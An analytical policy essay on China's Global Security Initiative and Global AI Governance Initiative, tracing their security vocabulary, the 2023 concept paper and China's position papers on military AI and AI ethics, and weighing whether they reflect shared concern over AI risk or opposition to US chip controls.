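# China's Global Security Initiative and Global AI Governance Initiative

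## Chinese security doctrine at home and abroad, and how to test the two readings

The Global Security Initiative (GSI) is a set of principles for relations between states. Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party general secretary, proposed it in April 2022, and the foreign ministry set it out in a concept paper in February 2023. In October 2023 Xi announced a second initiative, the Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI). The concept paper and the GAIGI both use the phrase "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security", which Chinese diplomats had by then repeated for most of a decade. Both texts came out after the United States had begun to restrict sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI models.

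Two readings differ on what China wants from the initiatives. On the shared-risk reading, the initiatives express real concern about dangers that AI poses to every country: loss of human control over AI systems, help with weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks and military escalation. On the anti-bloc reading, they serve mainly to oppose sanctions, export controls and US-led technology blocs, meaning groups of states that share advanced technology among themselves and restrict others' access to it.

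Both readings can be true. A government can fear AI that escapes control and resent chip controls at the same time, and Chinese officials do raise both concerns together. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* (2024), an article for the party's main theoretical journal, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, told officials to control risks from AI, data and biology. He also told them to oppose unilateral sanctions and "decoupling" and to improve China's means of retaliating against sanctions. The useful question is therefore how much weight each concern carries, and which one gives way when they conflict. Answering it requires some knowledge of the vocabulary, because the same few words are used in China's domestic security policy, its diplomacy and its statements about AI.

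### Holistic national security

Xi introduced the domestic doctrine on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a party body that he chairs. The doctrine, *zongti guojia anquan guan*, is usually translated as "holistic national security". Xi listed its parts in order: the people's security is the aim, political security is the root, economic security is the foundation, and military, cultural and social security are the safeguards. He ended by saying that the whole rests on promoting international security.

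The white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) defines the core of "political security" as the security of state power and of the political system, which in China's case means keeping the Communist Party in power. It mentions the people's security first but calls political security the "primary goal". The government also instructs officials to stop nonpolitical risks from turning into political ones, so a food scandal, a failing bank or a chatbot can become a matter of regime security.

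The doctrine also covers a growing number of fields. Yu Tiejun (2024), in *全球安全倡议* (The Global Security Initiative), traced the increase from eleven in 2014 to twenty. The original eleven ranged from politics, territory and the military to ecology and nuclear security. Party documents then added overseas interests, biology, space, the polar regions and the deep sea, and later finance, food, AI and data. AI has therefore been a separate national security field since before the GAIGI existed. The expansion began before Xi. Liu Yuejin (2014), in *非传统的总体国家安全观* (A Non-traditional Holistic View of National Security), counted the word "security" in party leaders' reports to each party congress and found it 4 times in 1992, 14 times in 2002 and 36 times in 2012. The doctrine remains in force. CGTN's *President Xi Jinping's remarks on national security* (2026), published by the state broadcaster on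 the speech's twelfth anniversary, still called it "fundamental guidance".

The clause about international security matters most for diplomacy, and the official English versions translate it differently. In Chinese, the promotion of international security is the doctrine's *yituo*, a support that one leans on. Xi's *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), the official translation of the 2014 speech, reduces this to an instruction to "promote international security". The English version of the white paper keeps the original sense with "supported by international security". In the Chinese wording, China's own security depends in part on conditions abroad, which gives a self-interested government a reason to care about a danger that starts in a laboratory in another country.

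The white paper gives priority to risks that could delay or derail "national rejuvenation", Xi's term for China's return to wealth and power. Those risks would include both a catastrophic AI accident and a lasting loss of access to advanced computing, so China has as much reason to care about chips as about AI accidents. In the paper's Chinese column, the government concedes that China still depends on others for some key core technologies, but the English column beside it has no such sentence.

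### The common security formula and its ancestor

Five weeks after the commission met, Xi used a different phrase with foreign governments. He spoke in Shanghai on 21 May 2014 to the Conference on Interaction and Confidence-Building Measures in Asia (CICA), a regional security forum that China then chaired. In *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation*, Xi (2014) called for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security in Asia" and explained each adjective in turn.

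Common security means respecting every country's security, with none seeking "absolute security" at others' expense. Comprehensive security covers traditional threats, such as armed conflict, and non-traditional ones, such as terrorism, cyberattack and natural disaster. Cooperative security means that states pursue security through dialogue, starting with less sensitive subjects. Sustainable security goes along with economic development, which Xi called "the greatest security" for most Asian countries.

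None of this mentions AI, but two of the adjectives have proved useful in arguments about it. If security includes non-traditional threats, an uncontrolled AI system belongs on the security agenda. If development is security, a country that withholds technology from a poorer one makes it less secure, and an export control becomes a security offence as well as a commercial one.

The speech was also aimed at the US role in Asia. Xi said that strengthening a military alliance aimed at a third party was "not conducive to maintaining common security", and that the people of Asia should run Asia's affairs. Takagi (2014), in *Xi Jinping's New Asian Security Concept*, noted that the speech came a month after President Obama stated in Tokyo that the US-Japan security treaty covered the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims. Takagi compared the appeal to Asians to the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century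 US policy against European interference in the Americas. Takagi also noted that Japan, Indonesia and the United States were only observers in the forum that Xi wanted to turn into a security platform for all of Asia.

Takagi saw the same pattern in the formula's predecessor, the "new security concept" of the late 1990s. Chinese officials put forward its ideas from 1996, the year Japan and the United States reaffirmed their alliance for the post-Cold War era, and used them to argue that military alliances were outdated. According to Liu, officials began using the name in 1997, summed up its core in 1999 as mutual trust, mutual benefit, equality and cooperation, and replaced "cooperation" with "coordination" in 2001. After 2006 the name largely dropped out of major party documents, though Xi still invoked it in Shanghai.

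The new security concept combined opposition to alliances with some real cooperation well before anyone applied its vocabulary to AI. In *China's Position Paper on the New Security Concept* (2002), the foreign ministry cited agreements on military confidence-building and mutual force reductions along China's borders with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. Those agreements limited China's own army. Takagi also found that the concept gave China a theoretical basis for joining multilateral security bodies it had previously treated warily. But Carlyle Thayer, who examined China's conduct in Southeast Asia, concluded that realist power politics heavily influenced its relations there, despite the concept's promises of equality and trust.

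### Is the formula a projection of the doctrine?

Chinese scholars commonly present the diplomacy as the domestic doctrine applied abroad. If they are right, one could read the GSI, and anything China says about AI under it, as an extension of a policy rooted in the party's hold on power.

The doctrine and the formula have different central adjectives in Chinese, though English translations can make them look the same. The doctrine's "holistic" translates *zongti*, roughly the whole taken together, while the formula's "comprehensive" translates *zonghe*, which suggests several elements combined. Translators often swap the English words. The white paper's section on *zongti* has the English heading "Emphasizing Comprehensive Security", and the English translation of Chen Yixin's article renders *zongti* as "overall". *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), issued by the foreign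 ministry, explains the formula's "comprehensive" in its English text as "a holistic approach". The doctrine and the formula still overlap in substance, since each joins traditional to non-traditional security.

The projection claim has better evidence than a shared translation. In his 2014 speech to the commission, Xi already asked officials to attend to China's own security and the world's common security together. According to Yu, Xi placed the whole four-part formula inside the doctrine in December 2020, as one of ten requirements he gave the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. The Politburo repeated the formula in November 2021 when it reviewed the national security strategy for 2021 to 2025. The GSI followed five months later, and the white paper lists both the formula and the GSI under the doctrine's heading on international common security.

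Yu himself calls the GSI the "presentation and extension" of the doctrine in international affairs. Zhao Kejin (2022), in *全球安全倡议的创新性* (The Innovativeness of the Global Security Initiative), describes it as the doctrine's application and development in global governance. Chen Xiangyang, Dong Chunling and Han Liqun (2022), in *Deep Comprehension of the Global Security Initiative*, wrote that the GSI enriches the doctrine's "World Chapter". Chen, Dong and Han work at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing, and published their statement less than three weeks after Xi's speech. This agreement among Chinese scholars should count for somewhat less because CICIR announced in the same text that it would use the GSI to advance its research on the doctrine, and a Chinese scholar has little to gain by arguing that two of Xi's ideas have separate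 origins.

They have separate origins, though, and Yu gives most of the evidence in a footnote. "Common security" comes from the 1982 report of a commission led by Olof Palme, the former Swedish prime minister, on how the two Cold War camps could avoid a nuclear war that neither would survive. "Comprehensive security" comes from Japan, where Masayoshi Ohira's government built a strategy around it in 1980 after two oil shocks. "Cooperative security" emerged in Australia, Canada and the United States around the end of the Cold War, and "sustainable security" grew out of the UN debate on sustainable development. Chinese diplomats had used many of these ideas for eighteen years before Xi named the domestic doctrine. Liu adds that the new security concept covered only external and international security. He considers the omission of domestic security its main defect and says the 2014 doctrine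 corrected it.

Wang Yi, then foreign minister, traced the GSI to a different source in April 2022, when he described it as an application of Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy, a separate branch of the official ideology. Yu accepts that the GSI began as a diplomatic initiative.

The dates fit absorption better than projection. China first assembled a diplomatic vocabulary, largely from foreign sources, and the party later added it to the doctrine. Since about 2020, the doctrine has therefore been a fair guide to how Chinese officials rank their concerns when they use the formula, but readers cannot deduce the purpose of a particular AI proposal from the doctrine alone.

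### Anquan and indivisible security

All of these texts are also ambiguous because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". English speakers in AI policy tend to use "safety" for preventing accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for defence against an adversary. The English translation of the white paper uses both words in the doctrine's core sentence, which says the approach centres on the people's "safety" and is grounded in political "security". The Chinese sentence uses *anquan* both times. The white paper also reports 21,800 workplace accidents in 2024 and warns of "color revolutions", and it treats both as matters of *anquan*.

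A Chinese call for international cooperation on AI *anquan* can therefore mean keeping AI systems under human control, protecting a country's data, public opinion or chip supply from a rival, or all of these at once. English translators usually choose one meaning without noting the ambiguity. In the concept paper's line on AI, the ministry's translators used "security" throughout. Whether a translation says "security" or "safety" should not count as evidence for or against the shared-risk reading. Readers have to infer from the context which danger the drafters had in mind.

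Indivisible security is the principle that no state should strengthen its security at the expense of another's. It entered diplomacy through the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Cold War camps accepted that each European country's security was inseparable from that of its neighbours. The principle does not settle who decides when one state's precautions harm another's security, and governments have exploited this gap. Russia invoked the principle in early 2022 to justify its military build-up before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

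Xi included the principle of indivisible security in the GSI two months after the invasion of Ukraine began. The CICIR scholars applied it much as Moscow had, blaming the crisis on NATO, which they said had ignored the principle and expanded eastward. They also extended it beyond military affairs, arguing that states seeking absolute security were unbalancing economics, science and technology too, and they listed "decoupling and cutting off supplies" among the harmful practices. The foreign ministry widened the principle further in the concept paper, calling security indivisible from development as well.

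The principle supports either reading when applied to AI. If a dangerous system built in one country can harm people everywhere, no government can make itself safe alone, which is close to what Palme's commission argued about nuclear war. But if the United States limits chip exports to protect its own security, China can call that a clear example of seeking security at another country's expense.

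The GSI is one of four broad initiatives that Xi has put forward since 2021:

- September 2021: the Global Development Initiative
- April 2022: the Global Security Initiative
- March 2023: the Global Civilization Initiative
- September 2025: the Global Governance Initiative

The GAIGI of October 2023 is narrower and is not part of this set, but Yu cites it as an example of China carrying out the GSI in a new field.

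### Four tests

The vocabulary fits both readings, so the evidence has to come from what China commits itself to and under what conditions. Four questions help sort that evidence.

One test is whether a text names a specific catastrophic danger. The white paper warns that AI and other new technologies bring "a host of unpredictable risks and challenges", which a government could write without having any particular danger in mind. If a text names loss of human control, or AI help in making a biological weapon, other governments can ask China about that danger and hold it to what it wrote. This is the weakest of the tests because naming a danger takes little effort.

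One test is whether a commitment binds China or requires it to give something up. A rule that slows Chinese developers, opens them to inspection or limits the Chinese military is hard to explain as only positioning against Washington. The border agreements of the 1990s met this standard. In its 2002 position paper, the foreign ministry allowed that security cooperation could take the form of a mechanism with "relatively strong binding force". A call for other countries to share their technology requires nothing of China, so it is weak evidence of what China fears.

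Another test is whether China accepts the same measure in a body it does not lead. In 2014 Xi proposed to build Asia's security order on a forum that China chaired, and Takagi observed that Xi left the ASEAN Regional Forum and the East Asia Summit out of the bodies he promised to support. Influence is the more likely motive if China backs a safety measure only where it chairs the meeting, and a less likely one if China signs a text that a rival drafted, at a summit that a rival hosts.

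One test is whether China makes safety cooperation conditional on the lifting of trade restrictions. A government that puts shared danger first should be willing to discuss it while the chip controls stand, whereas one that wants above all to end the controls has a reason to withhold those talks as leverage. The test is not conclusive, because states bargain even over things they badly want, and Washington can attach conditions of its own. Unconditional cooperation would not refute the anti-bloc reading either, since China could cooperate on safety and still denounce export controls in every other forum.

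## The Global Security Initiative concept paper of February 2023

Xi proposed the GSI on 21 April 2022 in a video speech to the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. Russia had invaded Ukraine eight weeks earlier, and Western governments had responded with sanctions. Reuters (2022) reported that Xi restated China's opposition to unilateral sanctions, though he did not directly mention those on Russia, and warned that economic "de-coupling" would not work. Reuters also noted that China had avoided giving Moscow help that could bring sanctions on China.

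Yao and Tian (2022) pointed out in *China's Xi proposes 'global security initiative', without giving details* that Xi did not explain how anyone would implement the six commitments in his speech. Alice Ekman, an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, wrote in *When the process matters more than the content* (2023) that Chinese diplomats had only a vague idea of what the initiative contained but had to mention it to foreign counterparts.

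The foreign ministry published a fuller text, the concept paper, ten months later. Qin Gang, then foreign minister, released it in Beijing on 21 February 2023, three days before the first anniversary of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. China also published a long attack on "US hegemony" on 20 February and a twelve-point position on ending the war on 24 February.

According to the ministry's summary, *Qin Gang Delivers Keynote Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2023), Qin said that the GSI "targets no particular country". He later complained that "external suppression and containment against China keep escalating". He also listed newer security problems that required joint effort: COVID-19, terrorism, data security, biosecurity, and the stability of supply chains and "scientific and technological chains". The summary does not mention AI.

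### The six commitments

The ministry kept the commitments in Xi's order and added a paragraph of explanation to each:

1. Common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security. The ministry calls this formula the "conceptual guidance" for the other five.
2. Sovereignty and territorial integrity. Governments must stay out of each other's internal affairs, and each country chooses its own political system.
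3. The UN Charter. The ministry blames present conflicts on states that disregard the Charter, and tells governments to reject "bloc confrontation" and "hegemonism".
4. The legitimate security concerns of all countries. This is the principle of indivisible security.
5. Dialogue. Governments should settle disputes by talking, without war or sanctions.
6. Traditional and non-traditional security. Governments should work together on regional disputes and on global problems such as terrorism.

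The commitments on sovereignty and the Charter restate positions that China has held for decades. Ekman considers non-interference the norm that the Communist Party most wants other states to adopt, because political security is the party's first concern. She expects China to use the norm to keep subjects such as Xinjiang and Taiwan off the international agenda. The ministry does not discuss how the norm affects AI governance. Verifying limits on dangerous AI systems would probably require some outside access to laboratories and data centres, and a strict rule of non-interference gives a government grounds to refuse that access.

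Under the fourth commitment, the ministry lists four pairs it considers indivisible: individual and common security, traditional and non-traditional security, security rights and security obligations, and security and development. The principle of indivisible security has long lacked a body to hear complaints and a standard for deciding which security concerns are "reasonable", and the ministry proposes neither.

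The war in Ukraine showed that the commitments can conflict, because Ukraine could appeal to the second, on sovereignty, and Russia to the fourth, on security concerns. The ministry calls sovereignty the "basic premise" and security concerns "an important principle", a ranking that would favour Ukraine, but it never applies this ranking to the war. It mentions the fighting only once, citing "the Ukraine crisis" as an example of a conflict to settle through negotiation.

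The fifth commitment contains the paper's bluntest sentence about economic pressure: "War and sanctions are no fundamental solution to disputes". Pairing the two let China express disapproval of both Russia's invasion and the Western response without naming either. The paragraph gives more attention to sanctions, however. The ministry says nothing more in it about war, but ends by opposing the abuse of "unilateral sanctions and long-arm jurisdiction".

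Long-arm jurisdiction began as an American legal term for a state court's power over defendants who live outside the state but have dealings there. Chinese officials use it more broadly, to mean a government applying its own laws to what foreigners do abroad. For example, the United States can penalise a Chinese bank for handling payments for a third country under US sanctions. Since October 2022 it has also required a licence to sell China certain advanced chips made in other countries with American technology. The concept paper's sentence on long-arm jurisdiction therefore bears more directly on AI chips than anything in its paragraph on AI.

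The ministry condemns only unilateral sanctions, not those of the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. It also wants all countries to build up their capacity for "non-proliferation export control". China accepts that governments may keep dangerous technology from spreading, but objects to who imposes the controls and for what purpose.

The sixth commitment lists terrorism, climate change, cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of global challenges, but not AI. This omission should not count for much against the shared-risk reading, because the drafters repeated the examples from Xi's April 2022 speech. China had already connected the GSI with AI before the concept paper. In August 2022, its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* encouraged all countries to implement the initiative and to build a framework for governing global issues "including AI".

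### AI among the twenty priorities

The longest part of the paper lists twenty "priorities of cooperation". The list begins with the United Nations, relations among major powers and nuclear war, then covers most of the world's regions, and ends with food, crime and climate change. The fifteenth priority covers AI and "other emerging technologies".

In the two-sentence paragraph on AI, the ministry calls for stronger international "security governance" of these technologies and for states to "prevent and manage potential security risks". It notes that China has issued position papers on military AI and AI ethics, and offers to talk more with other countries. It also proposes "an international mechanism with broad participation" and governance frameworks, standards and norms "based on extensive consensus".

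The neighbouring priorities on nuclear weapons, data and biology make a useful comparison.

| Priority | Danger | Existing agreement or text | What states should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Nuclear war | Nuclear war | Non-Proliferation Treaty; joint statement by the five nuclear-weapon states, January 2022 | Comply with the statement; hold talks among nuclear-weapon states; support nuclear-weapon-free zones |
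| 13. Information security | "Various cyber threats" | China's data security initiative and its regional versions with Arab and Central Asian states | Follow through on the regional initiatives; write global rules on digital governance |
| 14. Biosecurity | Risks from biological research and laboratories | Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which are voluntary | Encourage scientists to consult the guidelines; strengthen laboratory biosecurity |
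| 15. AI and other emerging technologies | "Potential security risks" | Two Chinese position papers | Talk more; set up a mechanism; develop standards and norms |

Only the nuclear priority names both a specific catastrophe and a binding treaty. The biosecurity paragraph identifies where the danger arises and cites a document for scientists to follow, but the treaty that bans biological weapons appears under a separate priority on arms control. The AI paragraph is most like the one on data. It refers to threats in general terms and expresses a wish for rules.

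This vagueness is partly due to the paper's date. In February 2023 there was no AI treaty for the ministry to cite, OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three months earlier, and few governments had said anything official about losing control of AI. But the ministry could still have called for a treaty, as it does in the next priority, on outer space, where it supports negotiating a legal instrument on arms control. For AI it asks only for frameworks, standards and norms.

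The paragraph also contains no complaint about technology restrictions, which is surprising because Chinese officials often raise them. The closest the concept paper comes is in priority 20, where the ministry supports "stable and smooth supply and industrial chains" in the same sentence as action on climate change. The AI paragraph alone therefore does not support either reading over the other. The two position papers that the ministry mentions there give China's more specific views on keeping AI under human control and on access to technology.

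### The 2021 paper on military AI

Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted both papers in Geneva to meetings of the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In December 2021, Li called the first paper China's first proposal on regulating military AI (Xinhua, 2021).

The foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) was much more specific than the concept paper published fourteen months later. The ministry warned of "serious harms or even disasters" from military AI, which could come about as one country misjudges another's intentions, trust between major powers weakens, and a conflict escalates. It also warned that military AI could spread to more users. The position paper includes the common security formula, so Chinese diplomats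 were applying it to AI before the GSI existed.

The ministry wrote that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. It called for human involvement throughout a weapon's life cycle, training for operators, and a rule that a person always bears final responsibility. It also said governments should avoid the "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences.

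To prevent an arms race, the ministry asked countries, "especially major countries", to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" and to show restraint in research and development. It set no limit on any weapon and proposed no way to verify compliance. China also gave up little by making the request if the United States was ahead, as was plausible in 2021. Other governments can, however, apply the published standard to China's own forces.

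The paper ends on access to technology, with the ministry opposing "overstretching the notion of national security" and calling for the removal of "man-made barriers" in science and technology. Both concerns therefore appeared in China's first proposal on military AI, ten months before the US chip controls of October 2022.

The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed the paper as "gibberish" because readers could not tell from it whether China intended to build weapons that kill without human involvement. The objection was fair, since the ministry had asked for human control while accepting in the same document that countries would keep "developing advanced weapon systems".

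Chinese diplomats came closer to an answer in their working paper of August 2022. They divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states could prohibit by a legal instrument, and "acceptable" ones, which each state would regulate in its own way. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- It carries enough of a payload to kill.
- It operates without human intervention or control during the entire task.
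- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- It can learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

Chinese diplomats proposed a ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". A weapon that selects its own targets and kills without human approval would therefore escape the ban if it had an off switch or could tell soldiers from civilians. Probably no army would want a weapon with all five characteristics. The diplomats also warned that general prohibitions could undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities".

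The proposal is mixed evidence for the shared-risk reading. Months before ChatGPT, Chinese diplomats described a machine that improves itself beyond human expectations and that nobody can switch off, which is recognisably a catastrophic loss-of-control danger. They were willing to outlaw it by treaty, but they defined it so narrowly that the treaty would hardly constrain the Chinese military.

China has continued to use the language of human control since then, including against Washington. When asked in March 2026 about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, Chinese defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said that weapon systems must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

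### The 2022 paper on AI ethics

Xinhua (2022) reported that Li submitted the second paper, the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance of AI* (2022), on 16 November 2022. He presented it at a weapons meeting, but it is mainly about how governments should regulate AI research and use within their own countries. Its recommendations do not deal with arms races.

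The recommendations do address human control, and more broadly than the military paper, because they cover all AI systems and not only weapons. Governments should require developers to ensure that AI "is always under the control of humans". They should also keep "worst-case scenarios" in mind, set up early warning of risks, and prepare emergency measures for AI products already in use. Developers should gradually make AI verifiable, traceable and predictable. Turning these recommendations into law would slow a government's own companies, which is a greater sacrifice than asking the United States to give up its military lead. But as recommendations, they leave each government to act according to its own "national conditions".

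In the section on international cooperation, the Chinese government told states to oppose "exclusive groups" and "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". The United States had announced its controls on advanced chips less than six weeks earlier. China had mentioned barriers in the military paper without suggesting a motive, but it now accused unnamed governments of malice. The call for human control and the complaint about obstruction both later appeared in the GAIGI.

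In the Jamestown Foundation's *The Global Security Initiative* (2023), John Van Oudenaren, who edited the foundation's journal on China, listed AI among the concept paper's main priorities. He wrote that the ministry had shown particular concern about autonomous military uses. This describes China's submissions in Geneva well, but in the concept paper itself the ministry mentions military AI only when it cites the title of an earlier document.

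### Critics and replies

Ekman argued that the twenty priorities were so numerous and general that the paper could hardly count as a constructive step against any of the threats it names. She found its shortest part, on platforms and mechanisms, more revealing. The ministry proposes there to work through the United Nations and through organisations in which China has strong influence, such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. It also promises conferences on the GSI, support for several Chinese security forums, and 5,000 training places over five years for security professionals from developing countries.

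Ekman concluded from this that the process mattered more to Beijing than the content. In her view, China would put the GSI label on as many joint statements, meetings and training courses as it could, while building up a circle of friendly governments. Some of what it labelled already existed, such as two regional data security agreements that China had concluded earlier and, in her word, "rebranded" as part of the GSI. The history of the common security formula and of indivisible security suggests that most of the principles were old as well.

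She still thought China was seriously trying to build an alternative "security architecture" with global norms, and that European governments would be wrong to dismiss the GSI as lacking substance. Analysts at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) similarly described the GSI as a campaign to promote rival principles of international security, above all non-interference and strong state authority at home.

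Van Oudenaren called the plan "post-American". He also found that the ministry had not addressed the contradiction between wanting the United Nations to remain at the centre of world security and China's promotion of a parallel institution with much the same remit.

Chinese officials and scholars have answered both criticisms. They answer the charge of emptiness by citing China's actions, though none of the examples here involves AI. In *GSI gains fresh backing as risks grow*, Zhao (2026) reported that Wang Lixin, who heads the foreign ministry's security cooperation department, said China had promoted peace talks on the Middle East and Ukraine and expanded security training for developing countries. The training, at least, is real, and at a 2024 summit with African leaders Xi promised 1 billion yuan in military grants and training for 6,000 soldiers and 1,000 police officers.

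Wang Fan, a former president of China Foreign Affairs University, responded to the charge that China was building a rival order by saying that it wanted to improve the existing one with more inclusive rules. He cited the International Organization for Mediation, a new body that China promoted, which he said would add mediation to the existing legal channels for settling disputes. His example does not quite answer Van Oudenaren, who objected to new institutions with overlapping jobs. Depending on how member states use it, an additional body can leave the United Nations as strong as before or draw away its cases and money.

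Wang Lixin's other remarks fit the anti-bloc reading better than her colleagues' assurances do. She said China would work with the Global South to "oppose hegemonism and power politics", terms Chinese officials commonly use for US conduct.

### Who has endorsed the GSI, and what that commits them to

At the launch in February 2023, Qin said that over 80 countries and regional organisations had expressed "appreciation and support". Ekman found the number hard to corroborate because no government had signed a memorandum or any other document. She identified a smaller set of public supporters, including Russia, Iran, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Cuba and Nicaragua.

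By April 2026 the official figure had risen to over 130 countries and international organisations. CGTN (2026) added that the GSI had appeared in more than 140 bilateral and multilateral documents by the end of 2025. These documents partly answer Ekman's objection, because outsiders can check a joint statement. The official figure still combines states with organisations, and a sentence of praise in a communiqué may count as much as a security agreement.

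Independent counts have been lower. *China's Global Security Initiative (GSI) in Focus*, from IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, put declared support at about 40 countries and said that vagueness had left others undecided. *Beijing's initiatives to revise the global order* sorted governments by their public statements, with a "silent" category for those that had made no official comment. It suggested that some of these wanted to avoid antagonising either China or the West. According to Van Oudenaren, governments in Southeast Asia, where the ministry had proposed a GSI "pilot zone", generally responded coolly.

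Endorsement alone commits a government to very little. The GSI is not a treaty, and the concept paper contains no membership rules, dues, reporting duties or penalties. Neither China nor the states that endorse the GSI have agreed through it to any limit on AI. Endorsing states associate themselves with a text that condemns unilateral sanctions and bloc confrontation, which many governments outside the US alliance system would do willingly. The number of endorsements is therefore some evidence of sympathy for China's complaints, but almost no evidence of agreement on AI risk.

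### AI at the GSI's forums

In the concept paper, the ministry promised to build more platforms for cooperation on emerging technologies. Two Chinese forums it named have since taken up AI, in quite different ways.

China's defence ministry runs the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a yearly defence meeting of officers, officials and scholars. In *Experts call for cooperation on tech upgrades*, Jiang (2025) reported that speakers at the 2025 meeting asked for more international cooperation and more open-source technology to manage AI's risks. They blamed weak governance on geopolitical fragmentation and unequal access to resources, both usual concerns of China's.

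In September 2026 the forum held a session called "Strengthening International AI Safety Governance", moderated by an officer from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. Feng and Shen (2026) recorded the proposals in *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum*. Obaid Al Ketbi, a former general from the United Arab Emirates, wanted governments to set "clear red lines" for military AI and audit the companies that supply it in conflict areas. Vladimir Norov, a former head of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, welcomed China's plan for a world AI organisation because AI development needed human oversight. David Santoro, the American head of the Pacific Forum think tank, said outside the session that AI arms control was not yet possible and recommended dialogue instead.

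These were individuals' suggestions, and Feng and Shen reported no agreement among governments. A retired Emirati officer made the most specific demand. Feng and Li's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security* (2026) reports that when Dong Jun, China's defence minister, formally opened the forum the next day, he repeated the common security formula and set out six priorities, none of them about AI. Xinhua's *China's defense minister urges vigilance against hegemonism, militarism* (2026) led with his warning about rival powers. Even so, a Chinese officer had chaired a public discussion of AI safety with foreigners at a forum where American representatives were present. Such contacts can be useful before governments are ready to negotiate.

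The other forum, in the eastern city of Lianyungang, belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. In 2024 China proposed ten public security measures there. Their subjects include risks from AI, cross-border crime and terrorism, according to Global Times' *China proposes 10 measures to handle new risk* (2024). A year later, the Chinese government announced that the forum's public security index, which assesses 50 countries, would include an AI security indicator for the first time.

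Companies also sell AI products at the Lianyungang conference. The organisers invited more than 2,100 people from 139 countries, regions and international organisations to the September 2026 conference, and more than 100 companies showed policing equipment alongside it. Xinhua's *Conference spotlights unity in security governance to bolster global stability* (2026) described one exhibit, a drone that uses AI to identify a target, lock onto it and catch it in a net. The exhibitor said it worked on stray animals, unauthorised drones and fugitives.

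## The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the GAIGI on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing of governments in China's overseas infrastructure programme. His speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), was mainly about the programme, then ten years old, and AI was a minor subject. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the text of the initiative the same day.

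The foreign ministry connected the GAIGI to the GSI within hours. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the spokesperson called the GAIGI part of China's effort to advance the development, security and civilization initiatives, but did not explain what the GSI had contributed to it. The spokesperson's list of the GAIGI's "core components" included opposition to exclusive groups and a system for testing AI by level of risk, but omitted the sentences on human control of AI and coercive trade measures.

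Five days later, in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023), Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text. The UN issued it on 30 October as General Assembly document A/78/565. Any member state can make such a request, and no government votes on the result, so the document number does not indicate support. Zhang filed the letter under five agenda items, including one on the treaty that bans biological weapons, a subject the GAIGI does not mention.

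China has continued to use the initiative's text. The Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025) reproduces it for a UN commission on science and technology, along with three later AI documents that China had issued or sponsored.

### The preamble and the eleven recommendations

The English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is about two pages long. Its preamble says that AI brings "huge opportunities" and also "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". It asks all countries to commit to the common security formula and to "put equal emphasis on development and security".

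The request for equal emphasis on development and security can be used to criticize governments that neglect security as they race to build powerful AI. It can also be used to criticize governments that restrict chip sales on security grounds, because those restrictions hold back another country's development.

Eleven recommendations follow. The drafters did not number them, but the order here is theirs:

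1. Develop AI for people's wellbeing, and use it on problems such as climate change.
2. Respect other countries' sovereignty and laws when supplying them with AI, and do not use AI to interfere in their affairs.
3. Develop AI for good, keep it from terrorists and organised criminals, and be prudent about military uses.
4. Recognise every country's equal right to develop and use AI, share the technology openly, and do not obstruct others.
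5. Test AI according to its level of risk, and keep it under human control.
6. Make laws that protect privacy and data.
7. Avoid bias and discrimination in data, algorithms and products.
8. Put ethics first, with guidelines, reviews and clear accountability.
9. Build international agreement gradually and by consensus, with many kinds of participants.
10. Use AI technology to prevent AI risks.
11. Give developing countries more say and more help, and discuss a UN-based institution to govern AI.

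Nearly every sentence turns on the word "should". The drafters set no deadlines and provided no way for a government to sign up.

### What came from the GSI

Some phrases in the GAIGI are almost identical to phrases in the GSI concept paper, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had published eight months earlier.

| Subject | GSI concept paper | GAIGI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security formula | "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security" | Same phrase | Carried over |
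| Rules | "governance frameworks, standards and norms based on extensive consensus" | "governance frameworks, norms and standards based on broad consensus" | Carried over |
| Equality of states | "equality in terms of rights, rules and opportunities" | "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" | Carried over, now about AI |
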